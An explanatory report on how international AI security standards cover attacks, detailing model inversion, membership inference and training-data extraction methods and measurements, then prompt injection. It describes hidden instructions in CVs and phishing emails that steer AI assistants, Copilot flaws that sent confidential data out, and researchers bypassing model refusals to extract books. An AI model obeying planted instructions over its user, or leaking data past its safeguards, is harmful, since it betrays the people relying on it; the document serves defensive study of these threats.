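# Gaps in international standards for AI security: generative AI, model inversion and what existing standards cover

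## Who writes AI security standards, and what it means to cover a threat

AI security standards are technical documents that set out how to protect AI systems from attack. AI systems need the protections in ordinary security standards, which cover things like passwords, networks and software flaws, but systems that learn from data have additional weaknesses. An attacker can corrupt the training data, craft an input that the trained model misinterprets, or query the model until its answers reveal information about the people whose records it was trained on. The standards that address these attacks directly are recent. ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in December 2025, and the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. Another European standard, prEN 18282, went to national members for comment in May 2026 and is still a draft.

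By late 2026 at least one standard names most of the known attacks, so the complaint that standards ignore them no longer holds. But few standards link an attack to a requirement with a test that a product can fail. An organisation can therefore follow much of the published text without finding out whether the attack still works on its own system. How much a standard demands depends on the type of document and the verbs it uses, and the committees that write standards aim to produce different things.

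### The committees

Standards bodies write technical standards by agreement among experts and national members. Two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittees draft the standards. SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, including management systems and cryptography. SC 42 covers artificial intelligence and advises other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications. AI security could plausibly belong to either subcommittee, and both have written on it. SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27090, and SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

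CEN and CENELEC, Europe's committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. According to Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, JTC 21 dates from June 2021 and brings together more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Part of its job is to write standards that support the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has a technical committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), which covers protecting AI from attackers, malicious uses of AI, the use of AI to improve security, and related societal issues.

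Mavroyiannos and colleagues wrote their review for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices. They listed all 886 standards that these four committees and ETSI's committee on testing methods had published or had in draft, 734 of them published. They then screened titles and scopes for the robustness, trustworthiness and cybersecurity of AI and for the reliability of safety-critical systems, and kept 28 published standards and 19 drafts. The selection reflects one project's needs, and much of SC 27's catalogue was never about AI, so 28 is not a count of AI security standards. It does suggest that anyone who wants to know what standards require of an AI developer has fairly few to read.

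### What each kind of document obliges anyone to do

Companies adopt a standard because a customer has written it into a contract, a certificate is worth having, or a law refers to it. A standard's existence alone doesn't bind them. The type of document also limits how much it can require.

ISO describes its technical reports as documents that inform rather than specify requirements, so nobody can comply with one or breach it. A technical specification may contain requirements, but it ranks below a full standard, often because the subject is still developing or because the experts have not yet reached the agreement that a full standard needs.

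A technical specification can define AI threats without requiring developers to defend against them. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) is a technical specification from TC SAI that updates a report by an earlier ETSI group. Its stated scope is to define what an AI threat is, distinguish it from other threats, and model how attackers relate to their targets.

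The main difference among full international standards is whether they give guidance or set requirements. A guidance standard, such as ISO/IEC 27090, offers advice that an organisation can use well or badly, but it sets no conditions for an auditor to check. A requirements standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI, sets conditions that an organisation must meet before it can claim to conform. Those conditions are the basis for conformity assessment, which is the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a standard or law.

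"EN" marks a European standard, and "prEN" marks a draft. An EN may contain requirements, recommendations or both. ISO's glossary describes EN standards as mandatory for CEN members. These members are national standards bodies, which must adopt the text as a national standard, but companies don't have to follow it.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of an EU law. The company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its own solution meets those requirements. JTC 21 is writing prEN 18282 with the AI Act in mind, but following it doesn't give a company that presumption while it is still a draft.

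### "Shall" and "should"

The provision, a single numbered statement, is the unit that matters within a document, and its verb determines how binding it is. ISO's drafting guidance assigns "shall" to requirements, "should" to recommendations, "may" to permission and the plain present tense to information. ETSI uses the same verbs and bans "must" and "must not" except in direct quotation, presumably to avoid doubt about whether "must" means the same as "shall".

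The verb in a standard's provision determines whether the provision is mandatory. If a standard says "The provider shall test the model for data poisoning", a provider must run the test to conform. If it says "should", the provider can skip the test and still conform. The drafting committee chooses the verb, and KAN (2015), a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, warned that a careless choice leaves unintended room for interpretation and makes a standard's users uncertain.

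A "shall" can also require very little. The minutes of one meeting would probably satisfy "The provider shall consider the risk of data poisoning". Many standards also have annexes labelled "informative", as all three annexes in ETSI's threat ontology are. Nothing in such an annex counts as a requirement, so a requirements standard can discuss a threat at some length without obliging anyone to address it.

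### Six levels of coverage

These distinctions combine into a scale of six coverage levels, meant to help readers compare standards. No standards body uses this scale. The provisions in the table are invented, and all of them concern model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive features of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters.

| Level | Invented provision | What it gives the reader |
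|---|---|---|
| Absent | "The provider shall restrict access to its servers." | Useful security, with no mention of the attack |
| Named | "Threats to AI systems include model inversion." | The knowledge that the attack exists |
| Described | "In model inversion, an attacker queries a face recognition model and builds up a likeness of someone in its training data." | An account of how the attack works |
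| Recommended | "The provider should round the confidence scores that the model returns, to hinder model inversion." | A defence that the provider may decline |
| Required | "The provider shall apply measures against model inversion." | A duty to act, which almost any measure would meet |
| Testable | "The attack in Annex B, run for 10,000 queries, shall yield a recognisable likeness of no more than 1 in 100 people in the training data." | A figure that a product can miss |

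A standard's level for an attack is the highest level that any of its provisions reaches. A general control that would help against the attack but doesn't mention it counts as absent. Such controls, including access control and logging, do hinder attackers, but they leave the reader to work out what to look for. ISO 27002, a widely used catalogue of security controls, is an example. *Input threats*, in the OWASP AI Exchange, an open online guide to AI security, finds that ISO 27002 fully covers logging and monitoring as activities but gives no details on the patterns that reveal an attack on a model.

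Required and testable provisions are easy to confuse because many requirements look like tests. "The provider shall test the model for evasion before release" obliges the provider to run a test, but any result satisfies it, so it counts only as required. A testable provision specifies an attack procedure or a measurement, a limit on the effort spent on it, and a result that counts as failure.

Limits on how often a user may query a model show the difference. "The provider shall limit the rate of queries" could be met with any limit, however loose. In an example from OWASP AI Exchange, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week, at one query a minute. A provision that set a maximum rate or a minimum delay between queries would give a tester a number to check. The test would show only that the limit works, and an attacker with patience or many accounts might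 still succeed.

The scale ranks how much a standard demands, not how much protection it provides. Good advice that developers follow may improve security more than a test so easy that every product passes.

### The threats, and where the list comes from

Comparing standards also takes a fixed list of attacks, preferably one from outside the standards themselves. The list below draws on two documents.

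The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, came out in March 2025, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list it. NIST restructured the section on generative AI from the January 2024 version and added an index of attacks. The report treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For each class of attack, it reviews defences and their limits.

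One of the report's aims is to give other standards a common vocabulary. The report is voluntary and has no legal force. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because they say it depends on the application, so the report does not give standards committees a threshold for acceptable risk.

The OWASP AI Exchange is a continuously edited website on threats to AI and the controls against them. It is run by OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for free guidance on software security. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says the site has over 300 pages and more than 170 experts in its author group, and anyone may copy the text without attribution. The Exchange sorts threats by the asset at risk, such as the training data or the model's behaviour, and by whether the attacker acts during development, through the model's inputs, or by breaking into the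 running system.

Through an official partnership, the Exchange also contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, has worked on both. His *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (February 2024) reported that JTC 21 had already adopted Exchange content verbatim. Judging the two documents only against the Exchange's list of threats would make their coverage look better than it is, because they share some of its text. Using NIST's definitions as well reduces this bias but probably does not remove it, because the Exchange's editors are mapping their own material to NIST's.

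The threats are these:

- In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data to change how the resulting model behaves.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters or with the training process itself, for instance by sending malicious updates to a model that many participants train jointly.
- Evasion means crafting an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output, such as an altered stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit.
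- Model inversion means reconstructing sensitive features of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters.
- Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, which is a disclosure in itself if the data came from patients with a rare disease.
- Training data extraction means getting a generative model to reproduce pieces of its training data.
- Model extraction, or model theft, means copying a model or its behaviour, by stealing its parameters or by querying it many times.
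- In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that turn a model from its intended use; jailbreaks, which aim to get round a model's refusals, count here too.
- In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.
- In system prompt disclosure, an attacker gets a model to reveal the hidden instructions that its developer or the application's designer gave it.
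- Misuse of an agent's tools means hijacking an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps by calling tools such as email, code or databases, so that it uses those tools for the attacker.
- In supply chain tampering, an attacker corrupts a dataset, a ready-made model or a software component before the developer obtains it.

The list is organized by technique, whereas the NIST index is organized by the attacker's goal. Prompt injection appears in that index under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so a comparison by goal would count it four times.

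The two taxonomies classify model inversion differently. Vassilev and colleagues put it under data reconstruction, and note that it produces images similar to those in the training set without recovering the training data directly. The OWASP AI Exchange's threat matrix puts it in the same row as membership inference. The two are worth separating because they have to be tested differently. Membership inference gives a yes or no about one record, which a tester can mark right or wrong, while a reconstruction only resembles the original, so someone has to decide how close is too close. A single provision on "inversion and inference" could easily be testable for inference but not for inversion.

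Misuse of an agent's tools is the least settled entry. Both documents treat it mainly as a consequence of prompt injection and similar attacks, and in March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that security research on agents was still in its early stages. This section lists it separately because a manipulated model does more damage when it can run code or send data out, and because the remedy is different. OWASP AI Exchange advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use the surrounding system to limit what an agent may do, since instructions to the model are unreliable.

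The list omits some attacks that the two taxonomies describe. Both include resource exhaustion, in which an attacker makes a model slow or expensive to run. NIST's also includes property inference, which reveals facts about a training set as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. The Exchange describes embedding inversion, the recovery of text from the numerical vectors that a document-retrieval system stores. Whether a standard covers any of these attacks does not affect its result in the comparison.

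## Model inversion and other attacks that recover training data

Three of the twelve attacks listed above recover information about training data: model inversion, membership inference and training data extraction. Researchers have measured all three many times, but the results vary so much with the model, the attacker's access and the scoring method that there is still no agreed figure for acceptable leakage.

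### How model inversion works

Model inversion works backwards from a classifier's output to an input. A face recognition model normally takes a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it can recognise. The attacker starts with a name and looks for a photograph that the model would match to it.

A high score is not enough by itself, because image classifiers also give high scores to some patterns that look like static to a person. The attacker therefore needs some idea of what a plausible photograph looks like, and searches for the x that maximises

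log f_y(x) + log p(x)

Here f_y(x) is the model's confidence in label y for input x, and the prior p(x) is how plausible x is before consulting the model. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an input given its label is proportional to f_y(x) times p(x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which x gives the highest value.

Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to a patch of static and 0.90 to a blurry face, and their prior probabilities are one in a billion and one in a thousand. Adding the natural logarithms of confidence and prior gives about −20.7 for the static and −7.0 for the face, so the search selects the face despite its lower confidence.

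The attacker starts from a blank or random image, works out which small change would raise the total, makes that change and repeats. The difficulty depends on the attacker's access to the model. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) explains that the strongest attacker has "white-box" access, which includes the model's gradients, and these give the best change directly. A "black-box" attacker has only the model's outputs and must estimate the best change by trying variations. Some models return a score for every label, while others return only the top label, which gives the attacker less information.

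*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of model inversion as "class-representative samples", meaning inputs that show what the model associates with a label. These are usually not copies of training photographs. When each label is a person, the output is a likeness of someone and can harm their privacy, whereas the label "cat" produces a generic cat, which harms no one's privacy.

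### From warfarin doses to generated faces

Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with an attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on the patient's genes. The attacker knew a patient's dose and some background, such as age and race, and tried to infer the patient's genetic markers. The markers had so few possible values that the attacker could try them all and keep the one that best fitted the dose, allowing for how common each value was. The guesses were up to 22% more accurate than guesses based only on how common each marker was, and about 5% less accurate than those of a model built specifically to predict the markers.

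The attack worked only slightly better on patients in the training data than on other patients, so much of what it revealed was a general link between genes and doses, which any accurate dosing model has to contain. A patient whose record was never collected could lose genetic privacy in almost the same way, and it's debatable whether a security standard for the model should count that as a leak.

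In 2015 Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked face recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. They used a person's name and the model's confidence scores to produce a blurry grey image of that person's face. With the best of these images, skilled crowd workers could pick the right person out of a line-up up to 95% of the time.

Later attackers improved the prior. Instead of adjusting an image pixel by pixel, they use a generative model, G, that turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic face, and search for the z whose face, G(z), scores highest. Nearly every candidate is then plausible, so the generator takes the place of the log p(x) term. Peng and colleagues explain the improvement geometrically, saying that the generator discards the parts of the gradient that point away from realistic images. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the method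 depends on a good generator whose images resemble the private data. An attacker may have one for faces but not for an unusual kind of medical scan.

Using a generator also makes it harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded, because the generator produces a convincing face whether or not it belongs to the right person. Researchers therefore use a separate classifier to check the identity of each reconstruction, and usually report the share that it matches to the intended person.

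Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, showed that such scores are fragile. They attacked face classifiers that had published defences against inversion, using the standard white-box attack with two ordinary changes: a different formula for the attacker's target and a learning rate (the size of each step in the search) ten times higher. On one type of network, leakage rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset they tried. The table gives some of their results on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

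| Defence | How it is meant to work | Right person, standard attack | Right person, best attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 97% |
| MID | Limits how much the model's internal features reveal about the input | 39% | 59% |
| TL-DMI | Uses the private photographs only to fine-tune part of the model | 15% | 46% |
| Trap-MID | Plants trapdoors that mislead the attack | 40% | 87% |
| NegLS | Alters the training labels so that the attack gets little useful gradient | 11% | 69% |

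NegLS looks like the best defence in the table under the standard attack, but it is worse than TL-DMI and MID under the adapted one. Most of its advantage came from disrupting the particular search that the standard attack uses. On CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, the figure for NegLS changed only from 34% to 36%, so it is also hard to predict how far the standard attack will misjudge a defence.

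The measured success rate depends about as much on the classifier used to check the reconstructed images as on the attack. Smith and colleagues checked the same images with a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial inputs. The share of correct identifications rose from 43% to 90% for one target model and fell from 82% to 46% for the undefended model. They don't treat either classifier's judgments as ground truth. All these tests were on face classifiers and assumed an attacker with full access to the model and plenty of outside data, which is more than most real attackers have.

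Removing information from training data may not help much against inversion either. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer trained models on images from which they had deleted more than 97% of the pixels. The attack still reconstructed the faces, and privacy did not improve significantly. They also trained a model on shuffled labels, which forced it to memorise its training set. It memorised over 99% of the examples, and the attack failed. In their account, inversion exploits the visible features a model has learned to rely on, whether or not it has memorised any photograph. Both papers come from one laboratory, and other groups may yet find exceptions. If the account is right, a test for memorisation would not detect vulnerability to this attack.

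### Membership inference

Membership inference works because models tend to respond slightly differently to records from their training data. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers from France's data protection authority, gives the example of a diagnostic model. The attacker submits a patient's file, and a confidence of almost 100% suggests the model was trained on that file, since it would usually be less certain about a new one.

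Some records are easy, however, and get high scores from any model. Stronger attacks allow for this by training "reference" or "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it. The attacker records how each one scores the record. If the real model's score looks more like those of the models trained with the record, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. The best-known version is the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which can require hundreds of reference models.

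Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA at scale. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained on each text once, with a conventional amount of data for their size, AUC stayed below 0.7. Some earlier papers reported about 0.8, but they compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed just by telling old text from new.

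Repetition raised the risk, with an AUC of 0.744 for a model trained twice on half the data and 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, so the exact figures may not apply to them. LiRA used 128 reference models for each attack, and few outsiders could afford to train that many copies of a commercial model. A developer running the same test on its own model would have to pay for the same training.

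### Training data extraction

Extraction is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because the text the model reproduces is itself the evidence. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover whole books from four models. In August and September 2025, the researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while the other two refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank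 them. The high figures were also unusual, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

High extraction rates for books are weak evidence of how easily personal data can be extracted, because a famous novel probably appears many times in training data, in whole or in quotation, while a private person's address may appear once.

Even an exact match does not always show that a model memorised the text, because a capable model can sometimes guess how a sentence ends. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84%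 of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a longer match is much better evidence of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues propose that researchers always make this comparison and use it to set the threshold for claiming memorisation. They also distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book lies in passages that an attacker could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The first figure might matter to a court considering whether the model contains a copy of the book. The second is more relevant to security, though it rises with the number of attempts an attacker can make.

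A model that resists extraction can still be vulnerable to membership inference. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, had most confidently marked as training data. LiRA was right about 713 of them, but none of those was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### What "inversion" means for a generative model

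A classifier takes a detailed input, such as a photograph, and produces a short output, such as a name. An attacker who wants the photograph has to work backwards from the name, so the attack is called inversion. A generative model produces the same kind of data it was trained on, so an attacker can recover training text by running the model forwards with a well-chosen prompt. This attack is called extraction.

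The word "inversion" is still used for attacks on newer kinds of model, but it has gained new meanings. For models that generate images, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes data extraction from "prompt-level inversion", which recovers the prompt from the output. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), inversion means training a decoder to recover a DNA sequence from its embedding, the list of numbers that a model uses to represent it. The sequence is an input to the model and need not have been in the training data.

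A provision that requires a chatbot's developer to "address model inversion" does not specify whether to protect the training data, users' prompts or stored embeddings. The developer could fairly claim to comply after protecting only whichever is easiest.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to return less information. A provider can round confidence scores or give only the top label, and coarse rounding defeated the query-only version of the 2015 face attack. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model's interface determines whether a user sees only text or also token probabilities and embeddings. Withholding such details can make a model less useful, since a doctor may need to know whether a diagnosis is 55% or 95% likely. It also gives no protection once the attacker has the model's parameters, which are public for an open-weight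 model. In extraction attacks, the generated text itself contains the training data, so the provider has to rely on refusals and filters, which Ahmed and colleagues bypassed.

Query limits slow an attack. At one query a minute, 100,000 attempts at a single passage of *The Da Vinci Code* would take about 69 days. But a limit that strict would make the service useless to most paying customers, and an attacker could get round it by using many accounts.

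Deduplication removes repeated passages from the data before training. This should help because, as the comparison between one and two passes over the data suggests, a text becomes easier to detect the more often a model is trained on it. Finding exact copies takes little compute. Near-copies are harder to find, and someone has to decide how similar two passages must be before one is removed. Deduplication can't protect a sensitive record that appears only once. It also seems unlikely to do much against inversion, if deleting nearly all the pixels did not.

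Other defences change how a classifier trains, and some of them reduce its accuracy. On CelebA, a method called RoLSS cut successful inversions from 46% to 5% under the standard attack, but in Smith and colleagues' tests the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 54%. A less visible effect is weaker resistance to evasion attacks. Torp and colleagues examined three defences and found that each percentage point of reduced leakage went with a drop of 0.31 to 5.4 points in accuracy on the adversarial inputs that such attacks use. If a standard required strong results against both inversion and evasion, there might be no current method that could meet it.

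### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the usual method, the developer limits how far any single record can shift the model during training and adds random noise to each update. The number ε (epsilon) caps the influence of one record, so a smaller ε means stronger protection and normally more noise. A second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any collection S of possible trained models, the definition requires that

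Pr[model from the first set is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from the second set is in S] + δ

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, note that this is naturally a bound on membership inference, and the derivation is short. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "yes, this record was in the data". If the record was in the data, the probability of a "yes" is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that it finds. If the record was not, it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Substituting these gives

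TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Developers choose a tiny δ, so it can be taken as zero here. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker finds at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7% of members, which is little better than the 1% that random guessing would find. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | e^ε | Most members found at 1% FPR | Most members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
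| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit (bound above 100%) | no limit (bound above 100%) |

At ε = 8 the bound is 2,981%, which guarantees nothing at that false positive rate. Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to answer "no" gives a second bound of 99.97%, which is no more useful. "Trained with differential privacy" can therefore describe a strong guarantee or almost none, and a provision that requires differential privacy without limiting ε requires very little.

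Real attacks are often much less successful than the differential privacy bound allows. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tested two attacks on data from a NIST challenge on genomic privacy. At ε = 10, neither attack identified any members of the training data at false positive rates of up to 3%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test had only 13 members and 103 non-members, so a single false positive amounted to a rate of about 1%. A better attack might also identify some members, whereas the bound covers every possible attack.

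Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy, and the loss can be serious. In 2014, Fredrikson's group simulated clinical trials of warfarin-dosing models with differential privacy and found that enough noise to stop the inversion attack also raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The model was small and the method was an early one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

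The guarantee also protects one record at a time. If a company trains on 50 photographs of the same person, hiding the influence of any one photograph may not hide the person's face. A developer can instead protect all of a person's records together, but that generally requires more noise for the same ε.

### The search for a standard measure

The leading candidate for a membership inference metric is the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and it has become the usual choice in research. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) makes it the main measure for privacy audits. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting it at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, alongside AUC.

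An average measure of an attack's success can conceal a serious breach. An attack that identifies a few patients with near certainty and learns nothing about the rest may have an unimpressive AUC. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%. One finds 2.76% of training-set members and the other finds 0.11%, although the weaker attack looks competitive on average measures.

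Jälkö and colleagues object that this measure is usually an average too. They cite an experiment in which an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% found 4% of members overall, but up to 99.9% for some individual records. A product could pass a limit of 5% even if an attacker could almost always tell that those people's records were in the training data. Measuring each record separately would solve this, but it takes many more reference models.

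They also found a bias in the usual procedure. Testers typically train each reference model on a random half of one fixed dataset, so the models share more data than independent ones would, and their scores vary too little. This makes members look easier to detect than they are. In the simplest case, a true AUC of 0.69 would be measured as about 0.76. Hayes and colleagues also sampled halves of a fixed dataset, so their modest results may be slightly too high.

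A different objection concerns how rare members are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that a training set is often a small part of the population, and gives a formula for the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the proportion of candidates who really are members. Take the attack that finds 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, about 98% of its accusations are right. If one in a thousand is, fewer than 4% are right. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, and only the attacker's prior knowledge has changed. An insurer with a short list of likely patients would be a real threat, while a stranger working through the phone book would mostly be wrong.

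The other two attacks, extraction and inversion, are further from having a common measure. Cooper and colleagues' definition of extraction lets the tester choose the number of attempts and the required chance of success. For inversion, Smith and colleagues recommend using attacks that adapt to the defence and evaluating the results with more than one classifier. This advice is sensible but does not set a limit on leakage.

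European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so regulators need to decide whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in an opinion on AI models. EDPB (2024) said that such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is "insignificant", and left authorities to judge this case by case. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, does not set a numerical threshold. According to the law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), an organisation would document each relevant factor and explain why the factors together make the likelihood insignificant. The draft also says that contractual bans on re-identification can supplement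 technical measures but cannot replace them.

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, states that when a provider relies on safeguards to take a system built on a non-anonymous model outside the GDPR's scope, its analysis must include the results of re-identification tests. Yet CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), which announced a project to build a shared library of such tests, states that no unified framework for coding them existed. The project was to run for 18 months from June 2025. Its call for testers covers membership inference, inversion and attribute inference (working out a missing detail about a known person). CNIL asks applicants what access to the model they can give and whether they can supply shadow models.

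A library like that could give standards committees a common procedure, but they would still have to decide what result to accept. The same leakage rate means something different for celebrity photographs than for HIV clinic records, for a downloadable model than for one behind a query limit, and for an attacker who already has a list of names than for one who doesn't. Any standard that set a figure would also have to specify the attack, level of access, query budget and scoring method, and probably the kind of data.

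## Prompt injection and other attacks on generative AI

Training data can leak from both classifiers and generative models, but prompt injection doesn't apply to classifiers, because they take no instructions. Someone who tampers with a classifier's input can do little more than cause a wrong label. A generative model follows written instructions and can reply with any text. Many applications also let it read outside documents and operate other software, so instructions that an attacker puts in a document can make the model misuse that software.

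### Instructions and data in one stream

An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any relevant documents into a single prompt, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command.

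Language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. They predict the next token from all the text so far, wherever it came from. Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to favour their instructions. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

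### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls only what they type. The attack may make the model answer questions its developer told it to refuse, or reproduce training data. The provider usually suffers most, and can also lose money if the application can do things the user can't, such as approve refunds.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a document, web page or email that the model will read on someone else's behalf. The person harmed is typically the user, who has done nothing unusual. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. Criminals have started to use the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 on emails that contained a conventional lure for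 the recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda, the security company that analysed the campaign, did not say how widespread it was.

A public competition gives some idea of how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

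Those rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200).

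The problem has persisted in deployed products, even though newer models have replaced the ones in the competition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three flaws that Cato AI Labs published on December 3, 2026. An email could cause Microsoft's office assistant to send confidential information to an outside server, even if the employee never opened the message. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The same research team had earlier found a similar flaw, EchoLeak. Its public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates from June 2025.

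### Poisoned documents

Many chatbots look up relevant passages in a collection of documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The collection may include a public wiki or customers' emails. An attacker who can add to or edit it can influence the answers without changing the model.

If the planted document contains instructions, the attack is indirect prompt injection. The document may instead contain only false statements. For example, if someone inserts a page with the wrong bank details for a supplier, the model can work exactly as its developer intended and still pass them on. This harms both the person who relies on the answer and the organisation whose name is on it.

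In a 2024 paper on an attack called PoisonedRAG, Wei Zou and colleagues reported that planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The attacker had picked the questions in advance and written the texts to match them, so the figure doesn't mean that five documents would corrupt a chatbot's answers in general.

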